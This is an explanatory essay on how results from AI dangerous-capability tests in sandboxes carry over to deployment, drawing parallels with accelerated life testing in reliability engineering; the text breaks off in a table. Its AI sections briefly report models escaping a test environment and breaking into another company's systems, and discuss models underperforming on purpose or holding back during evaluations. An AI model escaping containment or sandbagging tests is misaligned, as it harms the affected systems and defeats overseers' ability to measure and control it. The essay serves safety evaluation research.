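# Extrapolating dangerous capabilities from restricted sandboxes to unrestricted deployment conditions

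## What does a sandbox test measure, and what changes in deployment?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Evaluators usually test dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits what the system can reach and use. The system is often an agent, meaning a language model that can run commands, read the results and choose its next step. Developers and governments use the test results to judge what the model could do under deployment conditions, which are the tools, network access, budget, time, users and opponents it would have once someone released or stole it. This judgement is an extrapolation because deployment loosens or removes most of the test's limits.

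In a simple test of hacking ability, evaluators give an agent a target machine, a command line, no internet connection and a fixed budget of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it may read and write in one attempt. If the agent spends the budget without breaking in, the evaluators report that it was unable to do the task.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "could not complete" an attack on Cooling Tower, a simulated network built around industrial control systems, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cautioned that this did not necessarily make the model bad at attacking industrial systems, since it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the network. It also expected larger budgets to improve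 results on its simulated networks. By May, a newer version of the model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version may simply have been better, so its success does not refute the earlier result, but it does show that "could not" stopped being true of Mythos Preview within weeks.

### Who runs the tests, and what rests on them

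In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) expected developers, outside researchers with access to the model, and independent auditors to run evaluations. They wanted the results to inform whether to train a model further, whether and how to release it, how tightly to guard it against theft, and what to tell outsiders. Government institutes and specialist firms now do much of the outside evaluation. One such firm, Irregular, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

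A negative result can strongly influence such decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the company's models against thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. To test for this, OpenAI had its strongest GPT-5.6 model work on widely used, hardened software, including browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. The model found credible weaknesses but did not independently turn any of them into a complete working attack. OpenAI counted that as evidence against the Critical rating and launched the models with the safeguards it had designed for High. The test gave the model much more opportunity than a short run with a tight cap would have, which makes the inference stronger, but it is still an inference from failed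 attempts.

The most obvious reason to contain a test is safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another AI company's systems. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the incident as a reason why tests should not perfectly reproduce the settings that matter most. Isolation also protects the measurement, because an agent with internet access may look up a published solution. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study of AI attackers on simulated networks, recommends cutting the network or tracking where each answer came from. Caps on tokens, steps, time and money keep tests affordable and comparable, as the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains, but they involve an unstated assumption that a larger budget would hardly have changed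 the score.

### What deployment changes

**Tools.** In OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, an agent must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and OpenAI gives it a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed. In CVE-Bench, another test OpenAI runs, the agent attacks web applications without seeing their source code. A real attacker who picks an open-source target can read the code and install any other software they want. New tools can also appear after the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* mentions that a model might one day use, as tools, other models that did not exist when it was evaluated.

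An agent with network access can search for known flaws in the exact software version it faces, download code that exploits them, and rent more machines. Looking up an exploit invalidates a test of skill, but the exploit is as useful to an attacker as one the agent worked out itself.

**Token budget and time.** The AI Security Institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task in the suite it uses to track trends, and up to 100 million in its simulated networks. It keeps the smaller cap so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that this understates what they can do. An attacker doesn't have to work within these limits. The average run at 50 million tokens cost the institute around $10, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Time is a separate constraint, since some tests stop after a few hours, while an intruder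 may have months.

**Number of attempts.** If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A 2% chance per attempt becomes 18% over ten attempts and 87% over a hundred. Whether an attacker gets a hundred attempts depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stateful targets, which the agent's actions change irreversibly, from non-stateful ones, which the attacker can reset or copy. A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords is stateful, so the attacker may have only one real chance. If the target is a program the attacker has downloaded, they can attack copies of it as many times as they can pay for.

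**Scaffold.** The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Its details can determine whether a run succeeds. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the scaffold compressed the agent's history to save space and discarded passwords the agent had already found, so the agent rescanned machines. An evaluator who saw only the final score might attribute the result to the model. Evaluators often choose a simple scaffold so that results are comparable, while a determined user can keep rebuilding theirs or have the model do it.

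**Further training.** Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can train it further for a particular task. That includes people who steal a model and people who download an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tried this on the company's open-weight model gpt-oss before others could. They trained one version on biological threat tasks, with web browsing, and another on hacking challenges. Even then the model scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High capability level. This test is more informative than one of the unmodified model, but it covers only the training that one team thought of and could afford. Wei and colleagues describe a cheaper method, in which the attacker builds a copy of the target, lets the model practise on it, and trains the model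 on the attempts that worked.

**Human help.** Many tests measure the agent alone. In deployment it has a user, who may be a novice or a professional, and the two together can fail at different points than the agent would alone. OpenAI reports that the main bottleneck in its longest tests of GPT-5.6 was judging which leads to pursue in depth and how to turn a crash into a usable attack. An experienced human could plausibly supply some of that judgement. The part of the Critical threshold that OpenAI was testing specifies "without human intervention", so a model can fall short of it and still be very useful to an expert. Help can also come from earlier intruders. In the tests behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model built on the progress that a different model had already made against the same target.

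**Live opponents.** Opponents usually make the task harder in deployment than in a sandbox. The AI Security Institute noted in April that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A released model also normally comes with its developer's safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters that block dangerous output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends testing without these safeguards to find the most a model could do, since attackers often find ways around them.

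Evaluators have varied only some of these conditions. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations of hacking agents, including tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes. Most allowed several attempts, up to 30 in Anthropic's case, and two varied the number of steps an agent could take. None let the attacker refine the prompts after each failure, retrain the model on its own successes or rework the scaffold. When Wei and colleagues allowed such changes, a few hours on a small cluster of processors improved an agent's score on a set of high-school hacking problems by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

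### Why a success and a failure are unequal evidence

Let x be the complete set of conditions the agent works under: tools, network access, tokens and time, number of attempts, scaffold, any further training, human help and opposition. Let p(x) be the probability that the agent completes the dangerous task under x. The sandbox has conditions x_S and deployment has conditions x_D. Evaluators estimate p(x_S) by running the test repeatedly, but the people who decide on release need to know p(x_D). The problem is what they can infer about p(x_D) from p(x_S).

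If the agent succeeds in the sandbox by solving the task rather than by finding an answer left in the environment, p(x_S) is above zero, and no later finding will change that. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound: the system can do at least this much. If deployment differed from the sandbox only by adding tools, tokens and attempts, the bound would carry over, and p(x_D) would be at least as large as p(x_S). These additions cannot reduce the best result a user could get, because the user is free to ignore them. But the user cannot ignore a defender who shuts the agent out, so success against an undefended network proves that the agent has an ability, but not that the ability would work against a bank's defended network.

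A model may fail a sandbox test because it lacks the skill, but it may also have lacked a tool, refused, or underperformed on purpose, or the scaffold may have discarded its notes. It may also have run out of its compute budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a growing problem, because newer models make better use of long runs.

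Statisticians have a name for what happens when the budget runs out. Censoring means ending observation before the event of interest, so that one knows only that it had not happened by then. The matching concept is the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment, provided it has not occurred yet. If h(t) is the hazard of success after the agent has used t tokens, the probability of success within a budget of T tokens is

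1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

A run that fails at T is evidence that the hazard was low up to T, but it gives no information about the hazard beyond T unless we assume something about the shape of h. The results table shows the same failure for an agent that was going round in circles and one that was two steps from the goal. But if the agent ended the run by giving up, more tokens would not have helped unless something made it continue. Wei and colleagues removed the give-up command from their scaffold to make the agent persist.

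Evaluators try to reduce misleading failures through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, scaffolds, computing budget or further training to bring out a model's full ability. Underelicitation occurs when too little of this work leaves a model's score below what it could achieve with effort that is realistic in deployment. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one type with a benchmark's original set-up, and 71% on its first attempt with a better scaffold.

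To release a model without strong safeguards, a developer has to believe that p(x_D) stays below some tolerable level under every reasonably likely set of deployment conditions, including those that the most capable attacker would arrange. That requires an upper bound on p(x_D), which a lower bound of zero does not provide. Yet *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that the major developers' standard procedure is for evaluators to think of ways a model could do harm, design substitute tasks, try to get the model to perform them, and assume that if it cannot, it is probably safe to deploy.

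Barnett and Thiergart think no test can supply an upper bound on a model's capabilities within current methods, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the limit. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. The two sides disagree less than this suggests about the risk of people misusing a model. Redwood argues that evaluators need only do better at elicitation than those people would. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outclasses the likely pool of lone terrorists, so if the team cannot get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably cannot either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that current evaluations are thorough enough or that evaluators could match a hostile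 state. They add that once the weights have leaked, attackers are in much the same position as the evaluators, who then lose the advantage the argument depends on. They also regard an AI system that acts on its own as a separate problem, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. Most of Redwood's analysis concerns a related difficulty, that a model might hold back during the test, and it calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

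So any available upper bound holds only against a particular kind of adversary and for a limited time. According to the Redwood account, no developer can imitate the whole machine learning research community, whose scaffolds and training methods keep improving after the test, so evaluations should be repeated as those methods improve. It is also unsettled how much effort is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the standard at what a motivated bad actor would do, but says there is always some further way to raise a score, so there is no clear place to stop.

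*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating every result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative safety margin between the measured result and the level regarded as dangerous. This seems right but leaves open how large the margin should be. A result at x_S isn't enough to choose the size, because the choice also depends on how steeply p(x) rises as each restriction is removed and whether it rises smoothly or jumps.

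## How do reliability engineers extrapolate from test stress to normal use?

Reliability engineers also use tests under one set of conditions to predict results under another. They estimate how long products will last in normal use by testing them under harsher conditions, whereas a sandbox usually gives an agent fewer resources than deployment would. But these engineers have studied for decades how results change between test and use, and how much a prediction depends on what they assume about that change.

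Reliability engineers test products under harsh conditions because good products take too long to fail in normal use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. At normal temperature and voltage, few if any components would fail in that time, and the engineers would learn little about the years after it. They therefore run an accelerated test, which uses harsher conditions than normal use to show quickly how long a product will last. They might keep the components hot for several months and use a model to convert the test time into years of normal use.

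The conversion normally applies to one failure mode, or one distinct way a product fails. Heat may speed up corrosion in a device but not affect a switch that wears out with use. Engineers therefore have to identify the failure mode likely to end the product's life before they choose a stress that accelerates it.

### Use rate, ageing rate and stress level

*A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (Thomas, 2015), written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes three kinds of acceleration. The simplest is to raise the use rate. A household that uses a toaster twice a day for 20 years puts it through about 14,600 cycles, and a laboratory can run the same number in 40 days at 365 cycles a day. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about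 10 months.

These calculations assume that the number of cycles a product survives doesn't depend on how quickly they follow one another. That assumption fails for a toaster that has no time to cool between cycles, and for some copier parts, which last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Engineers can allow for this by raising the ratio of the test rate to the normal rate to some power p, which they estimate by testing at two or more rates.

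Products age even when nobody uses them. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that consume the active materials in a stored battery, so a battery that lasts 10 years in storage at 25 °C might last only six months at 55 °C.

Engineers can also raise the stress on a unit, such as voltage, pressure or mechanical load. A unit fails when its strength drops below the stress on it, so it fails sooner under higher stress. Some variables act in more than one way. For example, higher voltage can both speed up a damaging reaction and put more strain on the material. Escobar and Meeker warn that in such cases engineers may know too little about the physics to justify a model.

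### Converting test time into use time

Let x be the conditions of a test, x_U the conditions of normal use, and T(x) the time a unit takes to fail under x. The most common model is

T(x) = T(x_U) / AF(x).

The acceleration factor, AF(x), is how many times faster engineers assume a unit fails under test conditions than in normal use. It equals 1 under normal use. If it is 20 in the test, a unit that would last 20 months in normal use fails after one month, so engineers multiply test lifetimes by 20 to predict lifetimes in normal use.

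Statisticians call this the scale-accelerated failure-time model. It assumes that one factor applies to the whole population, so if the median unit fails 20 times sooner, the weakest 1% of units do too. This assumption won't hold if two reactions contribute to failure and heat speeds up one more than the other. Even when it holds, engineers need to know how the factor depends on the stress.

**Temperature.** For heat they usually use the Arrhenius relationship, which describes how the rate of a simple chemical reaction rises with temperature. The acceleration factor is the reaction rate at the test temperature divided by the rate at the use temperature:

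AF = exp[E_a × 11605 × (1/θ_U − 1/θ)].

Here θ is the test temperature and θ_U the use temperature, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and 11605 is a physical constant. E_a is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV). In a one-step reaction, it is the minimum energy needed for the reaction to occur. The larger E_a is, the more the reaction rate depends on temperature.

Escobar and Meeker apply this to an electrical component with an adhesive bond, designed for use at 50 °C and tested at 120 °C. Experience with the product suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. If the median unit lasts six months in the test, the predictions are as follows.

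| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Predicted median life at 50 °C | Test time equivalent to ten years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12.9 | 6.5 years | 9.3 months |
| 0.5 eV | 24.5 | 12 years | 4.9 months |
| 0.6 eV | 46.4 | 23 years | 2.6 months |

If the median unit has to last ten years, then with the same test results the product falls well short at an activation energy of 0.4 eV and passes comfortably at 0.6 eV. The activation energy has such a large effect because it is in the exponent, where the gap between the two temperatures multiplies it. Testing at 80 °C would narrow the range of factors to between 3.4 and 6.2, but simulating ten years of use would then take about one and a half to three years. Escobar and Meeker cite a rule of thumb from R. A. Evans, who wrote on accelerated testing in the 1970s and 1990s. Evans considered factors of 10 reasonable but thought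 much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination".

Both theory and experience support the Arrhenius relationship. Svante Arrhenius found it by observation in the late 1800s, and Henry Eyring's later physical theory of reaction rates led to a similar formula with an extra temperature term. The extra term usually matters little. For a failure in the metal layers of an electronic device, tested at 160 °C for use at 90 °C, Escobar and Meeker calculate a factor of 491 from Arrhenius and 586 from one version of Eyring. That difference is much smaller than the difference between using activation energies of 0.4 and 0.6 eV for the adhesive bond.

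Either formula is harder to justify for a real product, in which degradation may involve many reactions. The formula can still work if one slow step controls the speed of the whole process, but Escobar and Meeker say that engineers usually cannot verify this completely. For some products, engineers can rely on experience instead. The relationship has such a good record in motor insulation that Wayne Nelson's textbook on accelerated testing advises engineers to suspect the data if they don't fit it. But Thomas cites Nelson's remark that many acceleration factors are company traditions whose origins people may have forgotten.

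**Voltage and other loads.** For voltage, pressure and similar stresses, engineers often use the inverse power law:

AF = (V / V_U)^n.

V is the test voltage, V_U the voltage in use, and n an exponent that engineers estimate from tests at several voltages. Escobar and Meeker give the example of insulation for electrical generators, designed to work at 120 volts per millimetre. Engineers tested 15 specimens at each of five levels between 170 and 220 volts per millimetre and stopped after 6,480 hours, when 39 of the 75 specimens were still working. The estimated exponent was 9, so the factor at 170 volts per millimetre is (170/120)^9, or about 23. None of the 15 specimens at that level had failed, and with a factor of 23 their 6,480 hours are equivalent to 17 years of normal use. An exponent of 7 would give about 8 years, and an exponent of 11 would give 34.

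The inverse power law rests mainly on experience. Escobar and Meeker derive it by assuming that the insulation's strength declines as a power of time and that the insulation fails once its strength drops below the applied voltage. But they note that this argument is not based on an understanding of what happens to the material at the molecular level.

When theory doesn't settle the form of the relationship between stress and life, engineers can vary it and see how much the prediction changes. Escobar and Meeker did this with S. Zayac for a test of metal springs, using a family of curves that included the inverse power law. They estimated the number of cycles by which 10% of the springs would break. The inverse power law gave 900 million, and a model in which the logarithm of life falls linearly with the spring's displacement gave 84 million. The power law fit the data better, but the other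 model couldn't be ruled out. The engineers also favoured the power law because of their experience with similar materials, but they could have designed for the lower figure to be cautious.

### How lifetimes vary between units

Units of the same design fail at different times, so engineers also need a probability distribution for lifetimes. A common choice is the Weibull distribution, in which the share of units that have failed by time t is

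F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β].

The scale η is the time by which about 63% of units have failed. The shape β determines how the hazard, the failure rate among units that still work, changes with age:

h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β−1).

The hazard rises with age when β is above 1, as it does for parts that wear out. It stays constant when β equals 1 and falls when β is below 1, which can happen when a few badly made units fail early. In theory, a large system's lifetime tends to follow a Weibull distribution if the system has many similar weak points and fails when the first of them gives way.

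In the scale-accelerated model, stress divides η by the acceleration factor and leaves β unchanged. A proportional hazards model instead assumes that stress multiplies the hazard at every age by the same number, Ψ(x):

h(t; x) = Ψ(x) × h(t; x_U).

The two models agree when lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, in which case AF = Ψ^(1/β). Escobar and Meeker note that the models agree for no other distribution. The conversion depends heavily on β. A stress that multiplies the hazard by 100 shortens life by a factor of 100 if β is 1, but only by a factor of 10 if β is 2.

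Engineers commonly assume that the shape parameter β is the same in the test as in use. Konar, Jat and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data*, drop this assumption and let temperature and voltage change the shape as well as the scale. Early and late failures then no longer share one acceleration factor. This flexibility may suit some products, but engineers must estimate more quantities from the same few failures. In Escobar and Meeker's experience, simple models of the right general form have been more useful than elaborate ones.

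### From hot tests to a prediction at 10 °C

Escobar and Meeker describe a test that combines these elements, on an electronic component they call Device-A. The engineers wanted to know whether the device would meet its target failure rate over 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C. They tested 165 devices at four temperatures. ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model*, a reference page for reliability software, lists every failure time and shows that all four tests ended at 5,000 hours, or just under seven months.

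For lifetimes at any one temperature, the analysis uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of lifetime follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. It assumes that σ is the same at every temperature and that μ follows the Arrhenius relationship:

μ = β₀ + E_a × 11605/θ.

This is a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of life against 11605/θ, and its slope is the activation energy. A computer then finds the values of β₀, E_a and σ that make the observed results most probable, treating devices still working at 5,000 hours as censored observations.

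The best fit has β₀ = −13.469, E_a = 0.628 eV and σ = 0.98. The last two columns of the table follow from those values.

| Temperature | Devices tested | Failed by 5,000 hours | Failures expected from the fitted line | Median life on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 | 13.7 | 1,300 hours |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 | 10.9 | 4,500 hours |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 18,000 hours |
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 | 0.002 | 212,000 hours |

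The line fits the data at the three higher temperatures well. At 10 °C it gives a median life of about 24 years, with roughly 0.1% of devices failing by 10,000 hours and 2.3% by 30,000 hours.

The 30 devices at 10 °C are only a weak check on this prediction. If the true median were a third of the predicted value, with the same spread, there would still be about a 90% chance of no failures among 30 devices in 5,000 hours. Yet about 19% of devices would fail by 30,000 hours, rather than the predicted 2.3%. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the slope of the line between 40 and 80 °C, and on the assumption that the line stays straight down to 10 °C. The slope is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the activation energy of 0.47 to 0.79 eV. That range alone allows the acceleration factor between 80 °C and 10 °C to be anywhere from about 45 to about 610.

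Liley (2015), in *An Overview of Accelerated Life Testing*, works through a similar case with 40 specimens of motor insulation, tested at between 150 and 220 °C for use at 130 °C. The predicted median life was about 34,200 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 18,400 to 63,900. To check the model, Liley first fitted a separate distribution at each temperature, then required the centres to lie on an Arrhenius line. The fit became only slightly worse, which supports the line over the temperatures tested. But none of the ten specimens at 150 °C had failed when their test ended, so the slope came mainly from the three hotter groups. Liley also points out that a confidence interval is calculated on the assumption that the model is correct, so the interval would be misleading if the relationship changed below the tested range.

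Engineers can reduce this risk when they plan a test. Liley recommends including a stress level as close to normal use as possible and testing a large share of the units there, since fewer of them will fail in the time available. The Device-A engineers tested 100 devices at 40 °C and only 15 at 80 °C, where most failed.

### Measuring gradual degradation

A pass-or-fail test records only that a surviving unit survived. Engineers can learn more from the survivors if they can measure each unit's condition repeatedly. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes in which failure meant a drop to 60% of the original brightness. No diode failed during the test, but the analysts had a record of each one growing dimmer. They fitted a line to each record, plotted against the square root of time, and extended it to estimate when that diode would reach 60%. They could then analyse the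 estimated times much as they would real failure times.

This involves an extrapolation in time as well as in temperature, but measurements let engineers check both. Thomas gives an example with lithium-ion battery cells, whose internal resistance rises with age. The model for the ratio of a cell's resistance at time t to its original resistance is

μ(t; θ) = 1 + exp(α + β/θ) × √t,

where α and β are constants estimated from the data, and β is unrelated to the Weibull shape. A cell reaches the end of its life when its resistance has risen by 30%. The analysts fitted the model to cells aged at 40, 47.5 and 55 °C. It gave an average life of slightly more than six months at 55 °C and 12.6 years at the use temperature of 30 °C, an acceleration factor of about 24. Because resistance rises with the square root of time, a cell at 55 °C needs to show a rise only about five times as large as one at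 30 °C, at the same age, for its life to be about 24 times shorter.

The analysts had also measured cells at 30 °C and left them out of the fit, so they could compare the prediction with data from the use temperature. If resistance had risen faster than predicted, they would have known that something was wrong with the model years before any of those cells was due to fail. The Device-A test could not give this early warning, because a device at 10 °C that was deteriorating faster than expected would have looked healthy until it failed.

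However, the plotted measurements at 30 °C cover at most the first 0.7 of a year, by which time the model predicts resistance to have risen by about 7%. They can show whether the model has the effect of temperature right early in a cell's life, but not whether resistance will keep following the square root of time for another twelve years. *A Decade of Insights*, a study of how lithium-ion cells age in storage, found that the activation energy changed over time, so an acceleration factor from the first few months might not apply later.

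Degradation data also require a measurement that tracks how close a unit is to failing, and a defensible threshold for failure. Thomas thinks engineers should make a serious effort to find such a measurement. If they can't find one, they still learn more by running units until they fail than by stopping at a required lifetime and recording which units passed.

### Tests that only look for weaknesses

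All the tests described so far are quantitative, because they are meant to estimate life or performance in normal use. Engineers also use the term "accelerated test" for a qualitative procedure, often called HALT (highly accelerated life testing). They expose a few early units to extreme heat, rapid temperature changes and vibration until something breaks. Then they look for the cause and decide whether to change the design.

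HALT can reveal weaknesses without a formula connecting test time to use time, but engineers still have to judge whether a failure could happen in normal use. Nelson describes a television transformer that manufacturers had already produced in the hundreds of thousands when a HALT experiment revealed a new failure mode. An engineer redesigned the transformer to correct it, yet none of the old design ever failed that way in use.

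Surviving extreme stress does not prove that a product has a particular level of reliability, though practitioners disagree about this. Gregg Hobbs, in a HALT handbook quoted by Thomas, states that the method improves reliability but does not measure it. Harry McLean maintains in another handbook that engineers can calculate a reliability figure from the results, but Thomas found his explanation vague. Statisticians generally side with Hobbs. Engineers can infer little about normal use from the number of hours a unit survives at an extreme stress unless they know the acceleration factor, which they cannot get from a test at a single stress level.

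Engineers can produce a figure from very few survivors if they assume the missing quantities. Thomas describes a Sandia component that had to withstand 14 hours of temperature cycling. To show with 50% confidence that no more than 4.5% of units would fail, the engineers needed 15 units to survive 14 hours each. They wanted to test only two. If lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with shape β, fewer units can stand in for more if each runs for longer:

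test time = required time × (units needed / units tested)^(1/β).

With β = 2, two units would each have to survive 38.3 hours. Engineers can shorten the test further by raising the stress and assuming an acceleration factor. But if β is really 1, two survivors at 38.3 hours support only the claim that no more than about 12% of units would fail, and each would have to survive 105 hours to support the original claim. Thomas notes that even 30 complete failure times determine β only to within about 15%. Engineers can't estimate β from two units that haven't failed.

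## When has this kind of extrapolation failed in engineering?

Accelerated tests mislead engineers when a product fails in the test for a different reason than it fails in use. *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998) describes the method as having "many dangerous pitfalls", and Thomas attributes many of them to incomplete knowledge of how the product fails.

### Two mechanisms in one product

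The Arrhenius relationship gives a straight line only if a single activation energy governs the whole process. Suppose a material degrades through two reactions at once. The total rate at temperature θ is then

R(θ) = A₁ exp(−E₁ × 11605/θ) + A₂ exp(−E₂ × 11605/θ),

where A₁ and A₂ are constants and E₁ and E₂ are the two activation energies. Either term alone would give a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of the rate against 1/θ, but the sum gives a curve. At high temperatures, the reaction with the larger activation energy does most of the damage because heat speeds it up more. As the temperature falls, this reaction slows down faster and the other one takes over, which is why, as Escobar and Meeker note, a single acceleration factor won't do.

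When the reactions run side by side, a straight line through the high-temperature data always overestimates the product's life, because the true curve flattens towards the use temperature. The error is in the safe direction if the reactions are steps in a sequence, each of which must finish before the next begins. The product then outlasts the prediction because the step with the larger activation energy becomes the bottleneck at low temperatures.

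A Sandia study of nylon parachute material found that it degraded faster at low temperatures than extrapolation from high temperatures would predict. The researchers aged specimens at nine temperatures from 37 to 138 °C, for up to five and a half years, and measured how much strength they lost. Thomas reproduces their plot with the two lines they fitted to it, which cross at about 98 °C. The slopes correspond to an activation energy of about 1.0 eV above that temperature and about 0.25 eV below it. If the lines represent two separate reactions, the one with the smaller activation energy causes about 9% of the degradation at 138 °C and 99% at 37 °C.

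Engineers who had tested only at the three highest temperatures would therefore have measured mostly a reaction that hardly matters in storage. The researchers wrote that a life predicted from the hot data would be "too high by many orders of magnitude". The fitted lines imply a somewhat smaller error, a factor of about 100 at 37 °C and 300 at 25 °C. A parachute predicted to last 100 years at 37 °C would then last about one year.

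A failure mode that dominates at high stress can also completely hide another. The following figures are invented, but the temperature conversion uses the Arrhenius formula.

| Failure mode | Activation energy | Median life at 120 °C | Median life at 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 eV | 1,000 hours | 68 years |
| B | 0.3 eV | 5,000 hours | 3.9 years |

At 120 °C nearly every unit fails through mode A before mode B can develop. Engineers who see only mode A predict a median life of 68 years, but in use most units fail through mode B within about four. Inspecting the failed units carefully wouldn't solve the problem, because when mode A destroys a unit after 1,000 hours, engineers learn only that mode B takes longer than that (a censored observation). To find mode B, they would have to test at lower temperatures for longer, or redesign the product to remove mode A and test it again.

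Some failures don't appear under high stress. Thomas notes that a hot test cannot detect a defect that appears only in the cold, which is one reason Sandia combines several kinds of test. In stress voiding, small gaps grow in the metal connections of an integrated circuit until the circuit breaks. Sandia has found that higher stress can prevent this defect, so a harsher test would make the circuits look safer than they are.

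### Failures that occur only in the test

The engineer who redesigned a television transformer to fix a fault its users never experienced made the opposite error, which wasted money but did not make anyone overconfident. But in a test meant to predict how long a product will last, a failure mode that exists only at high stress can make the product look more durable than it is.

Suppose engineers test a product at 80 and 120 °C for use at 50 °C, and the true activation energy is 0.5 eV. Units should last 5.3 times as long at 80 °C as at 120 °C. If an extra failure mode at 120 °C cuts life there to a third, the ratio rises to 16, and the engineers infer an activation energy of 0.83 eV. They then predict that units will last 12.5 times as long at 50 °C as at 80 °C, when the correct figure is 4.6. The predicted life at 50 °C is almost three times too long because the extra failures made life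 appear more sensitive to temperature than it is at lower temperatures.

Escobar and Meeker report a case from testing light-emitting diodes. A new failure mode appeared at the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps. When the engineers at first included those measurements, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use, so the analysts left the measurements out of the final model.

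An analysis of related data went wrong because of its model. The analysts added a term that let the effect of temperature depend on the current, which improved the fit at high temperature and current. When they extended the model to normal use, it predicted that the diodes would fail sooner than in the test. This was implausible, so the analysts could tell that something was wrong. A model that overstated life by a factor of three would have been much harder to catch. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data usually reveal only the most serious faults in a model, and typically give no useful information about faults near the conditions of use.

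### Running a product faster than its users do

Raising the use rate seems like the safest way to accelerate a test, since the product does the same thing in the test as in normal use. Engineers use the term reciprocity for the assumption that speed does not change the number of cycles a product survives. This assumption held approximately in a 1979 study of electrical insulation, where raising the voltage frequency from 60 to 412 hertz made the insulation fail about 6.9 times sooner, which is the ratio of the two frequencies.

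Reciprocity breaks down for the copier parts that last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Engineers who assumed reciprocity would overestimate how long these parts last in an ordinary office. Suppose they test the copier at ten times the normal rate, and the true acceleration factor is 10^0.8, or about 6.3. If a part fails after one month in the test, they will predict that it lasts ten months in normal use, but it will last 6.3. They would underestimate the life of the toaster that has no time to cool during its test.

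A fast test also removes the time between uses. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos describe ignoring this idle time as a common mistake in accelerated testing. The test that fits 12 years of a washing-machine bearing's loads into 10 months leaves out more than 11 years in which metal could corrode or grease could dry out. If the bearing fails for either of these reasons, the number of loads is the wrong measure of its age.

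Engineers have strong reasons to take the risks of extrapolation. A fatigue test loads a metal specimen repeatedly until it cracks. At 50 cycles per second, 100 million cycles take about 20 days. A faster machine would save weeks, but it could also heat the specimen and change the number of cycles it survives.

### Assuming how lifetimes vary

The Sandia plan to test two units for 38.3 hours, instead of 15 units for 14 hours, shows how much a conclusion can depend on a number nobody measured. The engineers believed this number, the Weibull shape parameter β, was 3.5 but used 2 to be cautious.

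The calculation works as follows. If lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with scale η, the probability that n units all survive t hours is

exp[−n × (t/η)^β].

Two tests without failures are therefore equally strong evidence if n × t^β is the same in both. Two units that survive 38.3 hours are worth

N = 2 × (38.3/14)^β

units that survive 14 hours. The engineers can then claim, with 50% confidence, a reliability R for which N units would all survive half the time, so R^N = 0.5.

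If β is 2, N is 2 × 2.74² = 15, and R is 0.5^(1/15) = 0.955, the target. If β is 1, N is 2 × 2.74 = 5.5, and R is 0.5^(1/5.5) = 0.88.

| True value of β | Hours each of two units must survive to support 0.955 | Reliability that 38.3 hours supports |
|---|---|---|
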